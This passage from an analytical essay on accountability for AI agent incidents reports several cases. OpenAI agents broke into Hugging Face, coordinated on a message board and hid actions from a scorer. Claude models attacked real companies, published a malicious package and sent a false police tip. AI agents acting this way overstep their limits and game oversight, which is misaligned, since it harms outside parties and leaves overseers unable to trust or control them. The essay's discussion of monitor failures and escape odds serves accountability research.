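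Much of what OpenAI calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" had already appeared in May, which weakens its reading too. Agents had met impossible tasks, left each other notes and reached the internet through Artifactory. On 26 May some had used exposed Hugging Face credentials, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. OpenAI may have discovered some of this only after the intrusion, so these events do not prove that any one person should have foreseen it. IAPS cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such incidents. An inquiry would need to establish who heard that warning.

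Both readings can be true. The agents' behaviour was misaligned, and people made the decisions that allowed it to develop and do harm. An investigation should not stop at "misalignment", but leaving it out would make the failed repair of Artifactory hard to understand.

### What the outside researchers examined

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix it. Their study therefore provides independent evidence about the agents, but not about why people at OpenAI ignored or misread the warnings. OpenAI also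 had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

Their evidence about the agents also has limits. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out. At one point their AI assistant gave too charitable an account of a malicious change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code.

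About 7% of the records contained false outputs that agents created while testing ways to hide their actions. The researchers saw only small, obvious tests of this kind. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the deception targeted the automated scorer.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any important cuts. They also admit that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. It would still be better if investigators didn't have to consider whether a report would discourage future invitations.

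### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the intrusion, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a pattern of misconduct in handling sensitive information. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to the contact with METR, and did not publish the details.

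The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without examples, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had received access to the account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it.

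In a joint letter, they warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might become an excuse to limit outside audits. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

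These accounts do not show who is right. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they treat the dismissals as strong evidence that OpenAI punished people for raising alarms, since a company can have good reasons to enforce confidentiality rules. But OpenAI has not given outsiders enough detail to check its explanation, and the dismissals may affect witnesses the same way whether or not it is true. An employee who knows what happened on 27 June now has a reason to be careful about telling an outside investigator. Reason's just culture is supposed to prevent this loss of trust.

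### Who should answer

The table applies the four conditions of the bridging rule to each actor.

| Actor | Contribution | Prior duty | Information and authority | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Carried out the attack | None | Does not apply | None |
| Team that saw the board in late May | No shutdown followed its observation | Depends on OpenAI's reporting rules | Knew something was wrong; authority unknown | Its managers |
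| On-call staff on 27 June | Advised against stopping the test | Probably, as part of their job | Knew about the board; power to order a stop unclear | Their managers |
| Leaders handling the July incident | Let the tests resume, if the decision was theirs | Yes, from their role | Knew about the compromise but not the board | OpenAI's executives |
| Research managers | Set the training rewards and test conditions | Depends on OpenAI's rules | Had authority; knowledge of the risk unclear | OpenAI's executives |
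| OpenAI's executives | Left gaps in monitoring and escalation | Yes, at least to the board | Had authority; knowledge unclear | The board's safety committee, courts and official inquiries |
| JFrog and Hugging Face | Ran or supplied software with flaws | To their customers | Apparently did not know of the flaws | Customers and courts |
| Legislators | Did not require reports on internal incidents | None to pass a particular law | Had authority | Voters |

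The on-call staff are the most obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone, because a reader can point to the day they gave the wrong advice. They should explain that advice, but they may not have known about the observations in late May, and OpenAI had not given responders a clear rule for such cases. The leaders who handled the July incident have a partial defence because they did not know about the message board.

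Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so that defence raises the question of who was responsible for making sure that findings from one alert reached the people handling the next. If someone was, that person should explain what went wrong. Otherwise, the executives who set up the process should explain why it had no owner. OpenAI now says it will specify which teams must respond to misalignment and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear before.

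The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask OpenAI's executives about this gap, and a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. They will need the names, messages and internal rules that OpenAI left out of its technical report, starting with anything the late May team wrote down and who received it.

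## Test on the wider record of AI agents exceeding their limits

The intrusion at Hugging Face could have been a freak event, since it involved about 1,200 agents, a shared message board and many impossible tasks. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their operators had permitted. These can be used to check whether the same conditions recur.

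### An audit of 22 incidents

To qualify, an incident had to be public, fall between January 2025 and 26 September 2026, and involve a language-model agent that used tools to do, or try to do, something its operator had not permitted. It also needed a first-hand account from the developer, the evaluator or a public body; press coverage alone was not enough. For each incident, Bouke coded the setting and dates, whether the agent could have finished its task within the rules, what let the forbidden action succeed, whether the agent stopped, and whether several agents worked together.

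| Finding | Incidents, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The environment let a forbidden action take effect | 20 |
| An environment meant to be isolated had an open route to the internet | 19 |
| The agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help | 13 |
| Several agents shared a channel that nobody had meant to give them | 7 |
| The task was impossible within the rules | 6 |

The first row is less striking than it looks, because a report written after an escape describes the attempt that worked. The other two incidents were experiments that kept all effects inside a sandbox. The audit would not include attempts that the barriers stopped, however many there were. The figure of six is also uncertain, because another nine reports leave it unclear whether the task was possible. Two coders agreed on this question in only 55% of incidents, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other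 recorded "unknown".

Open internet connections and persistent agents are common in the known cases, and groups of cooperating agents are less common. But the audit did not record whether anyone had seen a warning beforehand, which matters a great deal for accountability in the OpenAI case. Like HFACS, the audit uses fixed categories, but it has none for supervisors or company leaders.

Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, came from ordinary use. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a larger record of agents in use, 695 incidents from two public archives. They concluded that what people can notice, stop or undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between the times it involves a person. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. With access inherited from an engineer, it bypassed a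 rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The customers who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and could not have stopped it.

Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023, so not all of their incidents are comparable to a break-in. But their main point, that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on its setup, still applies to accountability. An investigator therefore needs to find out who chose the settings.

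### Calculating the chance of an escape

Bouke also offers a formula that separates an agent's behaviour from the weaknesses in its surroundings. He treats a run as a series of attempts, such as commands, and defines an escape as an action that has an effect outside the permitted limits. The chance of escape on each attempt is e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and b is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed.

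A run can also end because the agent finishes its task by permitted means, with chance s, or stops safely, with chance g. Stopping safely means declaring the task impossible or passing it to a person. The total chance that the run ends on a given attempt is h = s + g + e, and the chance that it is still going after t attempts is (1 − h)^t. Adding up the chances of escape over K attempts gives:

**Chance of escape within K attempts = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)**

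Suppose an agent has an impossible task, so s = 0. It tries something forbidden on 5% of attempts (a = 0.05), its surroundings let 40% of those succeed (b = 0.4), and it stops safely on 3% of attempts (g = 0.03). Then e is 0.02 and h is 0.05. Over 20 attempts, the chance of escape is 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 0.26. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change | Chance of escape |
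|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| Halve a, for example through better training | 0.14 |
| Halve b, for example through tighter permissions | 0.14 |
| Double g, so that the agent gives up more readily | 0.20 |
| Halve K, so that the agent has only 10 attempts | 0.16 |
| Set g to zero, so that the agent never stops safely | 0.33 |

Safe stopping matters more in longer runs. With unlimited attempts, the agent in this example would escape 40% of the time, because it would usually stop first. An agent that never stopped safely would be certain to escape eventually. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If ten agents like the first one worked independently, the chance that at least one escaped within 20 attempts would be about 95%.

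Some evidence suggests that giving agents a way to stop can help a lot. Bouke cites a test in which GPT-5 received programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. When the researchers let it flag a task for a person to review, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The option may have made the model more likely to stop, less likely to try cheating, or both.

The simple formula assumes that the chances stay the same throughout a run. Real agents learn from failed attempts, and Bouke gives a more general version for chances that change. The larger problem is a lack of data. Besides the incidents, Bouke examined 102 published evaluations of agents. Of these, 87 recorded forbidden effects or cheating, but only 26 fully counted safe stopping as a result in its own right. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and none recorded everything the formula needs.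 In one study that Bouke cites, an agent tried a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A collection of incident reports would probably have included only those three.

Even with perfect data, the formula would not settle who should answer for an escape. Bouke notes that the developer mostly controls a and g, through training and instructions, while the environment's operator mostly controls b, through isolation and permissions. Halving a has the same effect as halving b, so the formula gives no reason to question either party first. It shows where a change would help, but a forum still needs the bridging rule to decide who should have made it.

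The two numbers also affect each other. An agent that finds it can take one forbidden action may try more, and one that is blocked may look for another way. Bouke therefore warns against treating a as a fixed property of the agent and b as one of its environment.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI both trained its agents and ran the environment they escaped from. Accountability is a more pressing question in four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic trained the models but its contractor Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the fourth on 9 September.

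In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. Over four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python code. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped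 when it identified the company as real.

The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. According to Bouke, who quotes Anthropic's account, the model tried to abandon its task with a command that did not work because of another misconfiguration. It then tried seven more times to give up. In the formula, the agent was willing to stop but g was zero, because somebody had supplied a stop command that did nothing. An investigator who saw only the break-in might have blamed the agent's persistence.

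The table maps the break-ins, together with a false tip that another Claude model sent to Philadelphia police in July.

| Level | Contributing factor | Case | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Anthropic had not yet set the security requirements that such contractors must now meet | Break-ins | Less scrutiny of the test environments |
| Technical management | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other, and nobody properly checked the connections | Break-ins | Claude could reach real systems |
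| Technical management | The prompts did not say which systems Claude could attack | Break-ins | Claude could treat any system it reached as a target |
| Technical management | Anthropic had never tested how Claude handled mixed signs of simulation and reality | Break-ins | The behaviour came as a surprise |
| Technical management | A task sent Claude to randomly chosen webpages | False tip | Claude reached a police form |
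| Operating staff | Nobody monitored the test logs closely enough | Break-ins | The attacks went unnoticed |
| Model and tools | Claude misread or disregarded signs that its targets were real | First three break-ins | Claude continued its attacks |
| Model and tools | The command for abandoning a task did not work | Opus 4.6 break-in | Claude could not stop the task |
| Model and tools | Outside companies had weak passwords and other basic flaws | Break-ins | Claude got in by simple methods |

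The top row is the least certain, because a manager below the leadership may have been responsible for requirements on contractors.

### Misaligned or misconfigured?

Anthropic first judged the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so treating everything they found as part of the exercise seemed arguably reasonable. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), admitting that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now judged that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions.

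The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It had written that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", and then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

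The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to the plan and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. When the evidence included an unambiguous statement that the system was live, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

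These results make it hard to describe the Mythos 5 case as an honest mistake caused by a bad prompt. But they don't show deliberate deception, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack it. It did this much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission. The research model stopped by itself, but in most reruns it carried on, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

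The misconfiguration was just as necessary to the harm. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Better models would not have removed the danger. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on the real internet.

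Isolation helps only when a test does not need the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it access. An inquiry into that case would have to examine more than the network settings.

Clearer instructions might also have helped, but perhaps not for long. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. The original runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The formula treats the chances as constant, which is only an approximation, since the agent became harder to stop as it continued.

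The revised judgement changes whom an inquiry should question. Under the July account, the main witnesses would be the people at Anthropic and Irregular who set up and checked the network. The September account adds the people who trained Mythos 5 and approved its pre-release tests. But Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, so an investigator could not yet connect the behaviour to a particular training decision. The gap in testing is easier to investigate, because somebody decided what the tests would cover.

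### Months without detection

Anthropic did not notice the break-ins at the time. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found three cases the next day among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not detected anything either.

The search also missed some runs that had internet access, including the one in January with the Opus 4.6 break-in. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. A faulty network setting explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why nobody knew for seven months. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

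Monitoring by AI may not close this gap completely. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled them. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught these behaviours reliably. A lab that now relied only on monitoring after the run would have little excuse, because there is public evidence of how it can fail.

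In July, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless review. That is a sensible way to get repairs done and avoids blaming a smaller contractor. But it does not identify who should have checked the connections, which under the bridging rule depends on what the contract required of each company. Neither company knew about the misconfiguration before late July, so each might claim it lacked the information to act. An investigator should therefore treat the decision to start testing without a proper check as a separate factor, and find out who made it.

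### One contractor and three developers

Bouke lists three intrusions by Google's Gemini in May 2026 and one incident involving Meta's Muse Spark in July, all in tests by Irregular. As with Opus 4.7, the models reached real systems that shared a name or address with their fictional targets. Gemini stopped each time it recognised that its target was real. Bouke found no statement about whether Muse Spark stopped.

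Counting Anthropic's four break-ins, six of the 22 incidents in the audit came from one contractor's tests, so they are not six independent signs of how often agents escape. A separate AcciMap of each incident would show an open connection and perhaps a careless developer. An investigator would have to compare the maps to see that three competing developers had the same supplier. This supports adding outside influences to HFACS, as the Australian version does.

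Gemini and Opus 4.7 each reached a real company, but only Gemini stopped. This difference also suggests that the contractor's mistakes are not the whole explanation, though it isn't proof, because the two models did not take the same test under the same conditions.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said their effects were minimal.

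The false tip to Philadelphia police was one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty. The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

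Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The tip does not fit that description well, because Claude had been told to try things on live webpages, and filling in a form is an obvious thing to try. A sensible agent would still not invent a witness statement about a murder, so the behaviour was misaligned. But the task's designer could have foreseen that random webpages would include some sensitive forms, so the designer's decision is easier to question than anything in the Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

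The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it. To judge the delay, a forum would need to know when Anthropic found the tip. If the company found it in October, the main failure was in monitoring, and the people who ran or reviewed the task should explain why nobody noticed it sooner. If the company found it in August, somebody would have to explain why it took weeks to tell the police.

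## Whether analysts agree and whether public evidence reaches the upper levels

A layered map can locate accountability only if analysts with the same record draw much the same map, and if that record covers managers and executives. Without that coverage, the upper half of the map will be guesswork. For example, an investigator who does not know when Anthropic found the false police tip has to guess who was responsible for the delay, and a second investigator may guess differently. Accident researchers have often tested whether analysts agree, with mixed results, but for AI incidents, gaps in the record are the bigger problem.

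### How to measure agreement

Suppose two analysts read the same 100 incident reports and decide, for each one, whether a manager failed to correct a known problem.

| | Analyst B says yes | Analyst B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Analyst A says no | 5 | 85 |

Two analysts give the same answer for 90 of 100 reports, so their percentage agreement is 90%. But in 85 of those 90, neither analyst sees a failure. At least one sees a failure in 15 reports, and they agree on only five of those.

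Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Each analyst says yes to 10% of the reports. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say no 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% of the reports anyway. Kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44**

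A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Values above about 0.6 are conventionally called substantial. If each analyst had said yes to half of the 100 reports and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Percentage agreement is most misleading when analysts are looking for something rare, as they are with HFACS, because only a few of its many codes apply to any one accident.

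### Do HFACS coders agree?

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when users made fewer changes to the original framework. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS themselves.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review had misrepresented three of the papers. By his count, only six of the 14 papers specifically examined agreement between coders, and five of those six found HFACS unreliable. The three disputed papers did report acceptable agreement overall, but they attributed it to coders easily rejecting codes that clearly did not apply.

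In one of the three, *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (2008), O'Connor asked 123 US Navy and Marine Corps aviators training as safety officers to code one of two real accidents. After two hours of hands-on practice, they used the Defense Department's version of HFACS, which then had 147 detailed codes. Only seven codes for one accident and ten for the other were chosen by at least half of the coders. O'Connor measured agreement with a statistic similar to kappa and set the threshold at 0.6, which in a yes-or-no choice requires about 89% of coders to give the same answer. None of those 17 codes reached it. Among the codes that most coders rejected, 72% reached it for the first accident and 88% for the second.

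Two experts had also coded the accidents. For one accident, they concluded that a violation had been "directed", a code for supervisors who break the rules, but only about 10% of the trainees recorded that code. An inquiry that relied on the trainees would probably have questioned the crew and missed the person who gave the order.

In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argued that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS and that organisations add them to suit their own needs. He thought the Defense Department should have cut the 147 codes instead of giving up on the framework. This answers only part of the criticism, because Burnham had also counted three studies of the original HFACS, two of which found it unreliable. Shappell said some studies got such results because they trained their coders poorly, used too few accidents, or asked coders to find the causes as well as classify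 them. Burnham reports that the Air Force had already stopped coding its less serious ground accidents, Classes C and D, in October 2015 because the department's version was unreliable.

Studies with better-trained coders have found better agreement. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues had 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day workshops, classify 95 real causal factors. Shappell cites this study as showing acceptable agreement. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts classify observations from heart operations, and reported kappas of 0.635 and 0.642, only just above the usual threshold. HFACS's creators took part in both studies. Ergai and colleagues gave their coders a finished list of causes, whereas O'Connor's trainees had to find the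 causes themselves, as real investigators do.

### Do AcciMap analysts agree?

AcciMap has no built-in list of codes, so Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, tested one for organisations that lead outdoor activities. The list has 14 broad codes for the parts of the system involved and 107 specific codes for what went wrong. On two separate occasions, eleven practitioners coded the same ready-made list of factors from four incident reports.

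| Comparison | Broad codes | Specific codes |
|---|---|---|
| Between practitioners, first attempt | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| Between practitioners, second attempt | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Each practitioner with their own earlier coding | 83.6% | 74% |

Goode and colleagues concluded that the scheme did not yet meet the requirements for reliability and validity. Their percentages are not directly comparable with the kappas for HFACS, but both sets of results suggest that analysts agree more on broad categories than on detailed ones.

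Neither O'Connor nor Goode and colleagues tested whether analysts would draw the same arrows or pick the same people to question, although these choices matter most for accountability. Until someone tests this, two analysts should map an incident separately before comparing notes, and should publish how far they agreed on the factors that at least one of them included. Where they disagree about a manager's role, the forum should ask for more evidence before relying on either map.

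### Language models as coders

Language models can read thousands of reports. In 2025, researchers had seven of them apply version 8.0 of HFACS to 200 drone incident reports from NASA's voluntary reporting scheme. They scored each model by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of assigned codes that were right) with recall (the share of right codes that the model found). Averaged over 18 categories, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.76. The best, GPT-4o-mini, had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.82, so roughly three in ten of the codes it assigned were wrong.

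The models did best on unsafe acts and worst at the organisational level. No model scored above 0.47 at spotting supervisors who had knowingly broken rules. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score for ineffective supervision from 0.37 to 0.81. A company that used a model to code its own incidents could change the number of supervisory failures in its statistics just by rewriting the prompt.

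Human experts averaged 0.73 on ten categories from the lower two levels, and the best model averaged 0.67. The test may have favoured the models, because the experts had produced the answer key by checking another model's output. It also left out the upper levels, supervision and organisation, where an inquiry would most need to know whether a model can replace a person.

Two studies compared language models, now well out of date, with human coders. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to code AI incidents by type of risk, who suffered the harm and which companies were involved. Its kappa against a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used an OpenAI model to pick out the incidents that happened at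 work. Its kappa against two researchers was 0.66 at first and 0.85 after they improved the prompt. The second figure is probably a little too high, because they measured it on the same 100 incidents they had used to find the model's mistakes.

Disagreement between coders may soon be only a minor obstacle for simple questions about what a report contains, but no coder can find a manager's decision in a report that doesn't mention it.

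### What the incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on press coverage. Journalists can usually find out what a system produced and whom it hurt, but they seldom learn who approved its release or what that person had been told.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from two databases. It sorts the failures behind each incident by stage, and an incident could have more than one.

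| Stage | Failures recorded | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Failure to anticipate a plausible use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use, such as deepfake scams (198) |

The nine release failures don't show that companies release their models carefully, because the coders looked for the problem that contributed most directly to the harm, and an executive's decision months earlier would rarely qualify. For instance, when lawyers filed AI-generated falsehoods in court, the coders recorded the model's false statement and the lawyer's failure to check it. Neither entry covers whether anyone at the developer had considered how lawyers would use the product.

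Li and colleagues report that they often could not infer what had caused a harm, and that they could not examine a system's components or controls using public data. They also suspect that failures in design and development are underreported, perhaps because companies have neither a duty nor an incentive to publish the problems they find. Data collection may be the exception, because some people have sued developers for copying their work.

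De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues tried to estimate how often developers were at fault. They studied 214 workplace incidents and concluded that "misaligned" AI had caused 179 of them, or 84%. They call a system misaligned if it has traits that workers did not want, such as being imaginative when a lawyer needed it to be practical. This definition covers much more than AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended. They used a language model to assess, from news coverage, whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait.

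To decide whether developers were responsible, the researchers asked 197 developers which traits they would want in an AI system for the same tasks. If these developers preferred the trait that had caused the problem, the researchers attributed the problem to developers. They reported doing so for 74% of the misaligned tasks, although their counts (293 of 378) give 78%. The survey is reasonable evidence that developers and workers want different things. An investigator could not use the 74% to hold any individual accountable, though, because the survey does not show who designed the systems in these incidents, what their managers had asked for, or whether anyone had warned them.

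News coverage sometimes covers managers' decisions. One of the incidents involved Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers, which could dismiss them with little human involvement. The coverage quoted an engineer who said that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits far outweighed "the collateral damage". This is useful evidence of how the company weighed the harm, but it became public only because an insider disclosed it.

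### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can be held legally liable for misleading statements. The filings represent the company as a whole, so they might include some of what the press leaves out. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by comparing 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one.

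In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, fewer than 2%, and revised their filings to refer specifically to another 23. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money. Disclosure is improving, with the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

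Filings can help an investigator judge one condition of the bridging rule, whether an actor had the information it needed. If a company has warned investors about a type of risk, its leaders can hardly say later that they had never thought of it. Tesla had given such a warning before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before 41%. But almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Such a sentence does not show that anybody knew about a particular fault or identify who decided to accept the risk.

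The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet. Richards and colleagues found that company statements elsewhere provide little of the missing information.

Other industries have had similar trouble. In *Injury causation in the great outdoors*, Salmon, Goode and Lenne found causes of outdoor-activity injuries at every level of the system. But they warned that the way organisations collected the data may have limited what the study could find beyond the people, equipment and surroundings at the scene.

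### When reviewers see more than the public

Labs hold much of the missing evidence, and outside reviewers have begun to see some of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, covers several matters that belong on the upper half of a map, including how the company monitors its own use of its models and how it reviews a model before staff start using it.

METR, the testing group, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An analyst who mapped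 Anthropic's safeguards from the public report would probably have judged whoever ran the monitoring too leniently.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from the report, so they depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down for itself. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

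Two further reviews in November drew on much more private evidence, but the public could see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers learn what the reviewers concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but cannot check the reasoning.

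Analysts with access to redacted evidence may still disagree about it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

### No failure or no evidence?

An empty upper half of a map may mean that nothing failed there or that nobody looked for a failure. Wiegmann and Shappell could not tell which was true of airline accidents. An investigator can make progress by asking how likely the source was to reveal a failure if there had been one.

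Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders contributed to an incident. She reads the company's internal emails and minutes, which she believes would reveal their contribution 80% of the time. If she finds nothing, either the leaders did not contribute (0.5) or they did and the records missed it (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The chance that they contributed is now 0.1 out of 0.6, or about 17%. If she had only press reports, which might reveal their contribution 5% of the time, the same calculation would give about 49%. Her numbers are guesses, but finding nothing in the press should hardly change her mind.

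The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much a map can depend on when it is drawn. OpenAI disclosed its role five weeks before it published the technical report that describes the earlier warnings. An analyst who drew the map in between would have had very little to put at the levels above the agents.

A lab that publishes nothing about how it approved a model may have approved it carelessly, or it may have thorough minutes that it keeps private, so a blank level on an accident map is not evidence of guilt. To avoid suggesting either, an investigator should enter one of three things at every level: a failure, with its source; "examined, none found", with a list of the records examined; or "not examined". If the company refused to provide records, the entry should say so. Reporting duties could allow investigators to replace some "not examined" entries with one of the other two.

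An analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion should mark the regulators' level "not examined", because nobody who wrote the main accounts set out to investigate a regulator.

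## Regulators and legislators as levels that can fail

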